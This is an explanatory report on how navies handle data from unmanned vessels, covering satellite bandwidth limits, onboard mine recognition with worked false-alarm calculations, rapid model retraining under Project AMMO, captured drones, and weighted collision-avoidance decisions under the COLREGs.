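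Slow downloads at sea were a large part of the problem, and users with higher priority could take over a shared satellite channel. Many files also had no labels, so an analyst might have to download several large images to find the right one. Analysts commonly said they spent 80% of their time searching for the right data and 20% analyzing it, and RAND's simulations supported that split.

RAND built a model of analysts' productivity and used a year of operational data to compare ways of sharing work. In 2014 most analysts worked on tasks from nearby units, so one site could be overwhelmed while analysts elsewhere were free. For images from Tritons, RAND used the model to estimate how often analysts would finish in time to help whoever had requested the analysis. Sharing tasks across a region raised that rate, and sharing them worldwide raised it further. As the number of Triton patrols rose,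 performance eventually fell however the tasks were shared.

RAND defined the "tipping point" as the moment when analysts could no longer complete a minimum number of tasks in time. It expected the Navy to reach that point as soon as 2016 if the Navy bought sensors as planned and changed nothing else. The Navy did not intend to increase the number of analysts.

RAND then simulated four designs and measured, among other things, how quickly a commander would learn of targets in the area.

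| Design | What analysts would use | Result when combining several kinds of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Separate databases and many separate programs | Worst |
| Applications | The same databases, with more tools and some automation | Better than the baseline |
| Consolidation | Shared software and a few central stores of data | Much better |
| Cloud | A shared index of labelled data, with raw data sent only on request | Much better, and easiest to expand as data grow |

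RAND recommended a cloud that would work with the one US intelligence agencies were developing. Sensor data would be labeled at the source. Ships would keep their own small clouds and share the labels, which take up little space. An analyst elsewhere would request the raw data only when the labels looked promising. RAND expected this to work even over poor and interrupted links.

The comparison with the baseline somewhat overstates the benefits of the new designs. RAND assumed that the Navy would share work among analysts regionally or worldwide under all three designs but not under the baseline, so some of the improvement came from better staffing rather than better software. The comparison among the three is fairer. RAND published the curves only in abstracted form, which shows the ranking but not the size of the gains. It found no design clearly less risky than the others.

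All three designs moved more of the analysis ashore, and RAND acknowledged that this could falter when an enemy disrupted communications. It also expected sailors to resist the change, noting that some captains and admirals a century earlier had resented receiving orders by wireless.

### What happened after 2016

RAND's forecast is hard to check because it depended on the Navy's buying plans, and RAND noted that tight budgets might delay the tipping point. The Navy did not declare the Triton ready for initial operations until the summer of 2023. The underlying problem predates the forecast. In 2005 the National Research Council listed limited link capacity and image processing among the main obstacles to wider use of UAVs.

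Moving data was still a problem in October 2022, when Chris Cleary, the Navy's principal cyber adviser, called the volume travelling between a UAV and its base "almost mind-boggling" and said the Navy was "really struggling" to decide which data most needed to travel, Inside Defense reported. Cleary asked how much data the Navy had to store, how much had to be readily available, and whether it could lose the rest. A year later, he still described moving data as a challenge, because ships at sea have no cable connection. By then the Navy had begun using Starlink and had awarded the satellite company Inmarsat nearly $1 billion for broadband, according to Defense One (2023).

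That same week in 2022, Raytheon engineer Steven Fino pointed out that if a cheap drone is lost before it can send its data, someone has to fly the mission again. General Atomics engineer Thomas Beaudette added that an enemy who shoots down a drone might recover the data stored on it. Beaudette thought the commander in the field should decide how much data to leave aboard, because the commander needs the information and bears the risk of losing it.

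The Navy Secretary cited Iran's brief seizure of some of the Navy's surveillance boats in the summer of 2022 as an example of the benefits of sending data away. The boats' information was all in the cloud and "we gave nothing up", the secretary said, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy secretary touts cloud* (2022). That protection depends on a link good enough to move all the data off a boat before anyone captures it.

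The Triton's recent record suggests that the Navy still buys sensors faster than it arranges to use their data. By March 2025, the Navy had received 20 of the aircraft with deficiencies that could prevent them from accomplishing missions, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). The test office, DOT&E, found in its fiscal year 2025 report, *MQ-4C Triton*, that the Navy had not fully implemented its plan for taking Triton data through the five steps. DOT&E had reported the same thing two years earlier. The Navy also had not demonstrated a reliable way to extract the aircraft's signals intelligence, and had fielded five new configurations without operational testing. Neither office gives a current figure comparable to RAND's 5%, so it is unclear how much of the data analysts now miss.

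### A shared picture of the Gulf

The Navy's best-known attempt to combine data from many unmanned craft began in September 2021, when it set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain. The unit was meant to improve the Navy's knowledge of activity in Middle Eastern waters and to deter attacks. It had a team of only about 20, according to The War Zone's *Navy’s Task Force 59 To Keep Tabs On Iran*, but it leased boats from companies and worked closely with industry and regional navies.

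By October 2022 the task force had built a mesh network linking its boats to operators at a control centre. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the region, said about 8,000 ships were moving in the Gulf and no person could pick out the one behaving oddly. He said software could, and called it "pretty accurate" in Military Times' *Navy boosting USV presence, network capability in Middle East* (2022). Cooper gave no error rate, but if the software wrongly flagged just 1% of the ships, operators would have 80 false alarms to check.

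The task force improved its network quickly. It tested a rudimentary version at sea with Saudi Arabia, and better ones with Jordan, Israel and NATO allies over the next three weeks. The last of these tests, off Portugal, included Starlink, which did not yet cover the Middle East. During a later exercise, Digital Horizon, watchstanders in Bahrain could see relevant data from several kinds of unmanned craft on one screen, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event*.

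Cooper announced in January 2023 that the unit was fully operational and that its boats had run safely for more than 30,000 hours (DefenseScoop, *Navy's Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability*, 2023). That is equivalent to keeping about three boats at sea continuously for the unit's first 15 months. The figure is good evidence that the boats could stay out for long periods, but it does not measure how many smugglers or attackers they helped to find.

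A control centre ashore can lose contact with all its boats at once. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit began Project Common Operational Database with the Navy in mid-2023 to keep shared data available when that happens. The project puts the database on devices in the field, so that vehicles and people within reach of one another can keep exchanging data without the link to shore. Such a database has to reconcile differences when contact returns, since two boats may have recorded the same tanker in different places.

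Three companies received prototype agreements in January 2024. Ditto's software synchronised data from the vehicles to give people a current picture. HarperDB's software collected and broadcast data, and let users see both the raw data and a display designed for them. Syntiant supplied recognition models that could run on the vehicles and be retrained. The companies demonstrated the system in several government-run trials, ending with one at Task Force 59, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024). The unit declared all three prototypes successful and said the system could share data without outside communications and connect to the fleet's command systems. It did not publish how many vehicles took part, how out of date the picture became or how often the database was wrong.

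The Gulf effort has since moved beyond surveillance. Task Force 59 launched an attack drone from the USS Santa Barbara in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US forces used three Corsair boats to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran in July 2026. A mistaken label in a shared picture could do more harm if commanders use the picture to choose targets.

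### Analysts, bunks and consoles

Remotely operated aircraft need large crews on the ground. When the US Air Force still flew the Predator, it needed about 170 people to maintain one patrol of Predators or the larger Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A patrol by the high-flying Global Hawk, on which the Triton is based, needed about 260 people, including about 160 imagery analysts.

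The Global Hawk largely flew itself. The National Research Council reported that a single keystroke would make it taxi, take off, carry out its mission and land, leaving the pilot mainly to deal with air traffic control and monitor the aircraft's status. A Global Hawk patrol still needed about 90 more people than a Predator or Reaper patrol. An Air Force spokesman warned against comparing them directly, since the Global Hawk offered far more surveillance. But the extra surveillance was also why it needed so many analysts, and automating the flying did not reduce their work.

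These numbers are old, and better software may have reduced them, but 260 people is close to the entire crew of a US destroyer. A ship operating small UAVs would need far fewer, but each console staffed around the clock takes three people working eight-hour shifts. Six such consoles would need 18 people, all of whom need bunks, food and relief when they are ill. The consoles also take up space that the ship needs for fighting equipment.

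George Galdorisi, a retired captain who works at a Navy research centre, writes in AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy* that most of the Navy's unmanned craft still need a controller's constant attention. He considers it a severe obstacle that the people who drive the craft, work their sensors and sort their data need space aboard ship, and he argues for more autonomy as the remedy. The analysts could instead work ashore, but the raw data would then have to go over the satellite link, which shipboard processing was meant to avoid.

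### Second looks at raw data

The best reason to keep people and raw data together is that people can go back to the data with a new question. Suppose analysts spend a week tracking tankers, and then learn that a small cargo ship may have damaged a seabed cable. They can trace where the cargo ship went if they have kept the radar data, but not if the aircraft reported only tankers and discarded the rest.

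RAND's advice to save bandwidth by turning sensors on only when there is a target would have a similar drawback. Hours of video of empty ocean are usually useless, as RAND says, but analysts could not go back and search the periods when the sensors were off. A vehicle could instead store the raw data and deliver them after it returns. This allows a second look, provided that the vehicle comes back and the Navy is willing to risk its capture with the data aboard.

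People do not always notice what is in the data they have. In March 2009 the submarine USS Hartford collided with the USS New Orleans in the Strait of Hormuz, injuring 15 sailors and causing $100 million in damage. A senior officer partly blamed watchstanders who had failed to recognise what their sensors were showing. Tired or overloaded analysts can also miss things. In 2008 a Pentagon advisory board found that much of the data the military collected was never reviewed.

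The arrangement is weakest in a war at sea, when a ship may lose its link to shore just as its sensors are detecting the most. Its computers would keep working, but it could not reach the large teams of analysts. Over a poor link, analysts could still request selected raw data, as RAND proposed, but they would depend on the labels to decide what to request. If a vehicle labels a minelayer as a fishing boat, they may never request the image.

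## Onboard processing that recognises objects and sends results

Analysts who doubt a label can request the image it came from while the link holds. This is much harder with a submerged UUV, because an acoustic modem may need minutes to send a single picture. The vehicle can instead search its own sonar images with automatic target recognition (ATR) software and send a short list of detections. Navies mostly want this for mine hunting, which is a demanding use because mines are rare, many harmless objects look like them, and a missed mine can sink a ship.

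### From sonar image to short report

Side-scan sonar images lose detail with distance. Synthetic aperture sonar keeps the same detail at any range by combining the echoes of many pulses along the vehicle's track, as if the vehicle carried a much longer sonar. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) describes two such sonars, which resolve about 2 cm in one direction and 3 to 5 cm in the other. A mine on the seabed typically appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where the mine blocked the sound.

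First, a fast detection program picks out small patches of the image that might contain something. The detector in *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2026) looked for strong echoes and produced 37,271 patches. A neural network then classifies each patch by scoring how much it resembles a mine. Engineers often call this a confidence score, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of a mine unless someone has checked that about nine in ten patches with that score are mines.

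Someone then has to set a threshold, and the vehicle sends a short report of every contact that scores above it, perhaps with a small image clip. A person on the ship reviews the report and can dismiss the contact, send the vehicle back for a second look from another angle or with a camera, or arrange for its disposal.

SeeByte, which sells recognition software, demonstrated most of this sequence off San Diego in September 2023. In *Advantages of Automatic Target Recognition Multi-Vehicle Synergy in Underwater Environments*, Liss, Nguyen and Mattern describe a small vehicle that combined sonar and camera images into one map of contacts. Users could filter the contacts by label, confidence, distance and how consistently they appeared. The vehicle went beyond sending results: it located a mine-like object to within a metre and then autonomously placed a charge at it. The software's confidence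 was as high at 40 metres as at one metre, but this does not show that it was equally accurate at both distances.

The detector and the classifier can each miss a mine. If the detector passes on 95% of the mines and the classifier keeps 95% of those, the vehicle reports about 90% of all the mines. A test that starts with ready-made image patches does not count the mines that the detector would miss.

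### The false-alarm calculation

Engineers use three measures to judge how well the software works. The detection probability is the share of real mines that it reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it reports as mines, although engineers also count false alarms per square kilometre. Precision is the share of reported mines that are real.

Suppose an area contains 10 mines and 2,000 harmless objects, such as rocks, oil drums and old tyres. The software detects 95% of the mines and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless objects. It then reports 9.5 mines on average, along with 100 harmless objects:

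$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 2000} = \frac{9.5}{109.5} \approx 8.7\%$$

The software correctly classifies 95% of mines and 95% of harmless objects, but there are 200 harmless objects for every mine. With 10 mines present, the operator therefore gets about 110 alerts, of which fewer than 1 in 11 is a mine. Raising the detection probability to 99% would increase the share of alerts that are mines only to 9%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 32%.

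Lowering the threshold increases both the number of mines found and the number of false alarms. The table below shows this for the same area, using invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Precision | Mines missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1% | 28 | 29% | 2 |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 110 | 8.7% | 0.5 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 410 | 2.4% | 0.1 |

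False alarms take up link capacity as well as the operator's time. At 5,000 bits per second, 110 reports of 200 bytes each would take about 35 seconds to send. Sending 110 image clips of 200 kB each would take nearly ten hours, or half an hour if each clip were compressed to 10 kB. The problem is worse in the search for submarines, where real detections are very rare. In *Adaptable Underwater Networks*, Hamilton, Holdcroft and colleagues (2020) expect most of the traffic in such searches to be routine network messages or false positives, which the network must either carry or filter out.

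The operator can reject false alarms but never sees the mines that the software missed. With the medium threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten mines is missing from the list, if the software misses each one independently, and the operator can't tell from the list whether this has happened. Human review can therefore raise precision but not the detection probability, which falls if the operator dismisses a real mine.

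A second look has the same limitation. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would cut the 100 false alarms to five and keep nine of the mines, so nearly two thirds of the remaining contacts would be real. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a rock shaped like a mine is likely to cause a false alarm both times. At five minutes per contact, the second looks would also take nine hours, and they would not find any missed mines because the vehicle would revisit only the contacts it had already flagged.

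### During the mission or after it

The older way is to recover the vehicle, download the full recording and have people review it, often with the help of ATR software. They can look at any part of the seabed the sonar covered, including the parts where the software found nothing. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) point out in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* that there is so much of this imagery that inspecting it manually is costly. People also miss things, especially after hours of empty seabed. By the time reviewers find something suspicious, the vehicle has left the area, so a vehicle has to go back. A ship may also have waited all day for a warning that the first vehicle could have sent in its first hour.

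A vehicle that recognises objects during its mission can report a contact within seconds and inspect it before moving on. This needs more computing power, which Hamilton and colleagues say may be infeasible on low-powered vehicles, and operators must accept the risk of recognition errors.

Navies can do both, and for mine clearance they probably should. A commander learns early from the alerts where some of the mines are. But before merchant ships can use a channel, someone has to conclude that no mines are left in it, and that depends on whether the software missed any. Onboard recognition therefore speeds up finding mines more than declaring an area safe.

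### Recognition on an unfamiliar seabed

Researchers have little data to train this software on. Synthetic aperture sonar needs a slow, very steady course, and Zhang writes that a day at sea often yields only a few dozen usable images. The earlier public datasets Zhang lists have 129 to 611 images each. Zhang's own dataset has more than 10,000, collected since 2023 over mud, fine sand, gravel and rock.

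Recognition software may not need huge amounts of training data if the data are relevant. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that learned from only 1,170 unlabelled sonar images before being trained on mine-like objects. It matched or outperformed DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. The test used patches already cut from the sonar images, so it did not measure whether the model could find objects in a full image.

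Moore and colleagues tested recognition on unfamiliar seabeds. They had sonar data from three places, and trained each network on two of them and tested it on the third. This is a much better test than holding back random images from a familiar place, though three places are a small sample of the world's seabeds. Sonar researchers have mostly used small networks because they feared that large ones would memorise the few available images and do badly on new ones. The team compared 14 networks of six designs and found that making a network larger often improved results substantially and never made them worse. All the large networks significantly outperformed two recent sonar models.

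Scores like theirs are hard to translate into a result at sea. One of their measures is the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection probability:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection probability}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection probability}}$$

The F1 score depends on how common mines are, because precision does. The software in the worked example would score 0.16. If the same area held 400 mines instead of 10, the software would score 0.86 with the same error rates. Moore and colleagues also report the F1 score at the best possible threshold, which they find by comparing the results with the right answers. This is a fair way to compare networks, but a vehicle's operators have to set the threshold before they know the answers, and the best threshold may be different on a new seabed.

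Other evidence suggests that models can perform worse on a new seabed. Zhang writes that existing models perform very well on data like their training data but suffer a "cliff-like performance drop" when the region, sonar frequency or viewing angle changes. One reason is that the same object can look different when it is partly buried or when the sonar approaches from another side, and two different objects can produce nearly the same echo.

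*BenthicDINO* (2026) reports a comparable test on shipwrecks, using a UUV's surveys of 28 sites in Lake Huron. The best model's outlines of the wrecks scored 0.445 for overlap with the true outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. This shows that good models can be far from perfect at sites they haven't trained on. It doesn't show how many mines such software would find, because outlining a wreck is a different task from flagging a mine.

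The US Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for research proposals, acknowledges that the Navy's existing software was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and performed worse in cluttered coastal waters. The Navy would consider an improvement significant if performance in those waters approached what it already required in easy ones. When a bidder asked whether the vehicles' sensors might change, the Navy replied that they probably would, but that it did not expect the software to work on datasets absent from its training. This is realistic for a research contract, but a navy may have to fight over seabeds that its software was not trained on.

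### Mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz

US forces spent about four months in 2026 clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* retells a Financial Times account of the operation. USVs and UUVs searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, mostly at night. When they found a suspected mine, divers could approach in inflatable boats and attach a charge, or a robotic craft could destroy it.

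The account describes sonar and divers but not recognition software, so people may have interpreted the images themselves. The best hint of software is a contract the Navy awarded in April, during the clearance, to Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco AI company. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, presents the contract as a way to improve mine hunting in the strait, but describes only what the software could do there. Domino's August article about its mine-hunting work, *Mean time to effect* (2026), doesn't mention the strait. Secrecy could explain the omission, but there is no good public evidence that onboard recognition helped to clear the strait.

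Even a full record of the software's alerts would not be enough to calculate its detection probability, because nobody outside Iran knows how many mines there were. The International Maritime Organization said in June that about 80 had been laid in key shipping lanes. But the Financial Times cited only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May, and analysts doubted some of Iran's claims. Shipping executives were confident that the southern part of the strait was clear, but less sure about the rest.

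By June, Britain had sent a new mine disposal system aboard the support ship RFA Lyme Bay and was finalising plans with France for a multinational clearance operation, according to Schuler (2026), in *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*. The US Navy has also ordered more Lionfish UUVs, partly for mine detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*.

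### Project AMMO

Domino's contract is part of Project AMMO, the US Navy's main effort to keep recognition software up to date as its vehicles move between seas. Alex Campbell, who leads Navy work at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, explained the problem by comparing the seabed of the Red Sea with that off Hawaii. "Your AI has to adapt to a different ocean," Campbell said, as quoted by Latent AI, one of the companies involved. The software also has to adapt to new mines and enemy tactics.

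Before the project, an update could take six months or more. According to Domino, the Navy tied software updates to hardware maintenance, so an improved model had to wait for the vehicle's next maintenance period. The Navy also struggled to tell how well its models worked in use, according to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*.

On 31 May 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for help, according to Fiddler AI. It received 30 proposals and chose five: Domino, Latent AI, Fiddler AI, Arize AI and Weights & Biases. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* quotes a Domino executive calling the company "the glue" between the others' tools.

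The tools form a pipeline, a fixed series of steps that the Navy can repeat whenever conditions change. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* page lists most of the steps. Staff monitor how a model performs after deployment and retrieve the sensor data from the vehicles. They retrain the model with the new data, convert it to run on the vehicle's computer, check it and install it. Arize's software groups similar images so that developers can quickly spot a kind of object that is new to the model.

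The Navy tried the pipeline at an Integrated Battle Problem exercise in the autumn of 2023. It collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and deployed them, according to a Navy statement quoted by Domino. Update time fell by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. The companies then began receiving production contracts, Verdict reported. Domino received $16.5 million in 2025 and the contract worth up to $99.7 million in 2026. The work now covers more than mines.

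The companies' figures differ slightly from that result. A Domino case study, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, gives two weeks, while Domino's August article gives six days.

| Source | Task | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily | Model update | 6 months | A few days | 97% |
| Domino case study | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks | 96% |
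| Domino case study | Deployment to vehicles | 6 months | 2 weeks | 92% |
| Domino, August 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |
| Domino, August 2026 | Deployment to vehicles | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |

The sources probably disagree largely because they count different things as an update. Retraining a model and installing it are separate tasks with different starting points. The cut from six months to six days matches the Navy's 97% reduction, while the two-week figures may describe an earlier version of the pipeline or a more cautious estimate. All the figures come from the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit or companies they paid, but they consistently put a job that took many months at between several days and a few weeks now.

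A UUV will usually have to surface or return to receive the new model and to deliver the raw data for retraining. Sending a fairly small ten-megabyte model through an acoustic modem at 5,000 bits per second would take almost four and a half hours.

The figures in the table are all times, so they don't show whether a model updated in six days is more accurate than the one it replaced. To show that the pipeline improves recognition, the Navy would have to compare the old and new models' detection probabilities and false-alarm rates on the same seabed, with mines or dummies in known positions.

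Retraining can make a model worse. In its 2023 call, the Navy asked for software that learns from operators' decisions in the field. If operators review only the alerts, the model will learn about its false alarms but almost nothing about the mines it missed. It might learn to ignore a certain kind of rock and therefore also miss a mine of the same shape. Retraining may also improve a model in one sea and make it worse in another, which is why the Navy asked for learning that would not affect earlier performance. A six-day cycle leaves less time to test for both problems.

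### Blurred images and decoys

Recognition can fail even on a familiar seabed if the sensor data are poor. Synthetic aperture sonar is especially sensitive to the vehicle's motion, and Zhang writes that rough seas can blur the image or ruin it. Sand can bury a mine, marine growth can change its echo, and murky water can make a camera useless for the second look.

A vehicle that collects poor images may report few or no contacts, which the operator could take to mean that there is little or nothing there. The vehicle should therefore also report the quality of its images and mark the ground it could not image properly, so that the operator can treat that ground as unsearched.

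An enemy can deliberately make matters worse. Mine designers already use shapes and materials that weaken a mine's echo, and a minelayer could scatter cheap decoys among the mines. In the worked example, 200 decoys that the software could not tell from mines would add 190 alerts, and precision would fall from 8.7% to about 3%. Even decoys that were quickly identified on inspection would take up time, because the vehicle or a diver would still have to visit each one.

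Raising the threshold would reduce false positives but also hide more real mines, so combining sensors is better. Liss and colleagues argue that checking a sonar contact with a camera reduces false positives. A drum that resembles a mine on sonar may be easy to recognise in a photograph. The Defense Innovation Unit names adversarial activity among the reasons for rapid retraining, but retraining would not help the first vehicle to encounter new decoys, because someone would have to recover enough of them to train on.

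### When the vehicle sinks or the enemy takes it

If a UUV sinks before anyone recovers it, its raw data are lost, but operators still have any contacts it reported during the mission. This is one of the best arguments for onboard recognition. However, operators could no longer check what the software discarded, so they would have to trust that the rest of the surveyed seabed was clear or survey it again.

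Capture is worse, because the enemy may get the data too. On 8 September 2026, Iran announced that it had seized a Dive-LD, a three-ton UUV made by the American company Anduril, near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Captain Tim Hawkins, a US Central Command spokesman, as saying that the vehicle had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the area. He called it an older model and said it had neither collected sensitive data nor carried classified sonar or radar.

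There is reason to accept part of this reassurance, since Trevithick (2026) reports in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* that the Dive-LD's designers expected navies to risk it in contested waters. But Stone and Jeans (2026) report in *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* that Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance aircraft in 2011 and later claimed to have copied it, and that Washington has treated such losses as serious in the past. Analysts say the vehicle's software has built-in defences, but these would have to withstand people who can work on the machine for months.

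Later that month, Iran claimed to have seized a second UUV, a REMUS 600, and given it to experts to retrieve its data. Central Command denied the loss and said it had "positive control" of all its operational drones, according to Stephen N R in *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure*.

If Iran did capture a mine-hunting vehicle with readable data, the sonar recording would show which routes the Navy had surveyed, and the contact list would show which mines it had found, so Iran would know which were still hidden. The recognition model might stay useful longer than the recording. With a working copy, an enemy could test decoys and new mine shapes until it found some that the software misidentified, and every vehicle with the same model would have the same weakness.

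### Checking what the software discarded

Keeping the raw data is the best remedy for missed mines, but it gives an enemy more to read if the vehicle is captured. If the vehicle stores everything and returns, people can review the recording, find the mines the software missed and use them to retrain it. If the vehicle deletes the data as it goes, those misses become impossible to find.

Encryption eases this conflict. A vehicle can encrypt its recordings with one key while the key needed to decrypt them stays ashore. An enemy who captured the vehicle would then get very little from the recordings, provided the vehicle kept no unencrypted copy. The recognition model is harder to protect, because the vehicle's computer needs it in usable form throughout the mission.

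The vehicle could also send random samples of the seabed that it did not flag. These would help reveal general problems, such as blurred images or a type of seabed that the model was not trained on, and a hundred clips of 10 kB would take less than half an hour to send at 5,000 bits per second. They would be a poor way to find missed mines. In the worked example, the roughly 1,900 unflagged objects contain an average of 0.5 mines, so a hundred random clips would include a missed mine in about one survey out of 38. Clips of contacts that scored just below the threshold would be a better use of the link, though they would not reveal a mine that the software had scored near zero.

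Dummy mines give a more direct check. If a crew lays 20 of them in known positions and the vehicle reports only 12, the crew knows that a 95% detection rate measured in another sea doesn't apply here, even though 20 dummies are too few to establish the true rate. After the mission, reviewers can check randomly chosen stretches of the full recording without seeing the software's list of detections. If they find a mine that isn't on the list, they should review the whole recording before letting ships through.

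## Onboard decisions on navigation, collision avoidance and lost links

A USV that misjudges a ferry's course may have two minutes to correct the mistake, and if its link is slow or broken, the onboard software has to make the correction. By contrast, reviewers can find a missed mine in a sonar recording hours after the mission, which is soon enough if no ship has sailed over it.

### The control cycle

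An autonomous boat repeats the same six steps, usually several times a second:

- It senses its surroundings with radar, cameras and a receiver for AIS, the radio system through which larger ships broadcast their position, course and speed.
- It tracks each contact by linking successive detections of the same object, which gives an estimate of the object's course and speed.
- It predicts how close each contact will come.
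- It chooses a course and speed.
- It acts by adjusting its rudder and engines.
- It checks whether it moved as ordered.

An error in an early step carries through to the later ones. Suppose two radar fixes of a ship, taken ten seconds apart, are each wrong by 20 metres in opposite directions. The ship's estimated speed could then be off by four metres per second, or nearly eight knots. Tracking software reduces such errors by averaging many fixes, but it then takes longer to detect that the ship has turned. A small wooden boat with no AIS and a faint radar echo may never be tracked, in which case the collision-avoidance software cannot steer around it.

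If a boat's engines are set for ten knots but its measured speed is zero, something has failed, and any vessel nearby may need to keep clear.

### How MOOS-IvP weighs several aims

MOOS-IvP, which grew out of work at Oxford and MIT, is open-source software for unmanned marine vehicles. MOOS passes messages between programs through a central database. Each program publishes its data there and receives the data it subscribes to. The IvP Helm chooses the vehicle's course and speed.

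The helm runs a set of behaviours, each with one aim, such as reaching a waypoint or avoiding a particular ship. As Benjamin (2026) explained in an MIT lecture, a behaviour takes in settings made before launch, sensor values and human commands, and produces a function. The function scores every combination of course and speed. A waypoint behaviour gives high scores to courses that lead to the waypoint, while a collision behaviour gives low scores to courses that pass too close to a ship.

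A solver then picks the course $\theta$ and speed $s$ with the highest weighted total:

$$(\theta^*, s^*) = \arg\max_{\theta,\,s} \sum_i w_i\, f_i(\theta, s)$$

where $f_i$ is the function from behaviour $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This is multi-objective optimisation, and *An Overview of MOOS-IvP and a Users Guide to the IvP Helm* (2010) describes interval programming, the "IvP" in the name, as a way to represent and solve such problems. Each behaviour approximates its function with simple pieces that cover a range of courses and speeds, so the solver doesn't have to check thousands of combinations one by one.

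Adding up scores often lets the boat satisfy several aims at once. For example, if forty courses would pass safely behind a ship, the boat can take the one that leads most directly to its waypoint. A simpler design would let the most urgent behaviour take control and ignore the rest.

Operators can group behaviours into modes and switch them on and off together. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) describes a contest in which teams wrote their own software for robot boats. Each boat had to keep two behaviours running at all times, one to stay inside the playing area and one to avoid collisions.

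### A crossing encounter

Suppose a USV is heading north at five metres per second, about ten knots. Another motor vessel is one kilometre north and one kilometre east of it, heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 200 seconds.

Under the COLREGs, a motor vessel with another crossing from its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way and should avoid crossing ahead of it if circumstances allow. The USV is therefore the give-way vessel, and the other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed.

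The software can calculate the time $t$ and distance $d$ of the closest approach from the other vessel's position $\mathbf{p}$ and velocity $\mathbf{v}$, both measured relative to the USV:

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{p} + t\,\mathbf{v}|$$

The table applies this to five options, using invented scores. The waypoint is far to the north, and the waypoint behaviour gives 100 points for heading straight there at full speed. The collision behaviour gives no points for crossing ahead or for passing within 200 metres. Beyond 200 metres, its score rises steadily with passing distance, reaching 100 points at 700 metres. The collision behaviour has a weight of 2, and the waypoint behaviour has a weight of 1.

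| Option | Closest approach | Time until then | Waypoint score | Collision score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 m | 200 s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Turn 30° to port | 366 m | 273 s | 87 | 0 | 87 |
| Slow to half speed | 447 m | 240 s | 50 | 49 | 148 |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 366 m | 158 s | 87 | 33 | 153 |
| Turn 60° to starboard | 707 m | 127 s | 50 | 100 | 250 |

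The two 30-degree turns would leave the same distance between the vessels, but the turn to port would take the USV across the other vessel's bow. The 60-degree turn to starboard would leave much more distance and be the easiest for the other crew to notice. The COLREGs call for early action that is large enough to be obvious. If the USV waited 100 seconds before making the same turn, it would pass only 354 metres away. If the other vessel turned 30 degrees to port just as the USV began its turn, the distance would be 366 metres, which is why a stand-on vessel has to hold its course.

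The weights matter as much as the scores. If the collision behaviour had a weight of 0.2, holding course would beat the best turn by 100 points to 94. MOOS-IvP can increase this weight as a contact gets closer, so the boat would probably still turn, but later than it should. A collision behaviour that is always running can therefore have too little weight to prevent a collision, so testers need to check the weights as well as whether the behaviour is switched on.

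Someone also has to choose the safe distance between vessels. *VORRT-COLREGs* (2021) describes a different planning method that lets users set the minimum distance to suit a captain's preference. In one of its simulations, a vessel overtaking another stayed at least 1,365 metres away. Most harbours don't have room for that much separation, though it would be comfortable in the open ocean.

### Where the rules call for seamanship

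Collision avoidance is easier when only two motor vessels meet in open water. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) considers four basic encounters of this kind, including crossing, overtaking and meeting head-on, and notes that the full COLREGs are far more detailed.

If a third vessel approaches from the USV's port side on its own collision course, the USV has to give way to the vessel on its starboard side and hold its course for the one on its port side, but it can't do both. An experienced officer might slow down early, before either rule applies, or make one large turn that clears both vessels. The COLREGs have no formula for this and rely on "the ordinary practice of seamen". Software that adds up scores may select a small turn that is wrong for both vessels, unless its designers have given small turns low scores.

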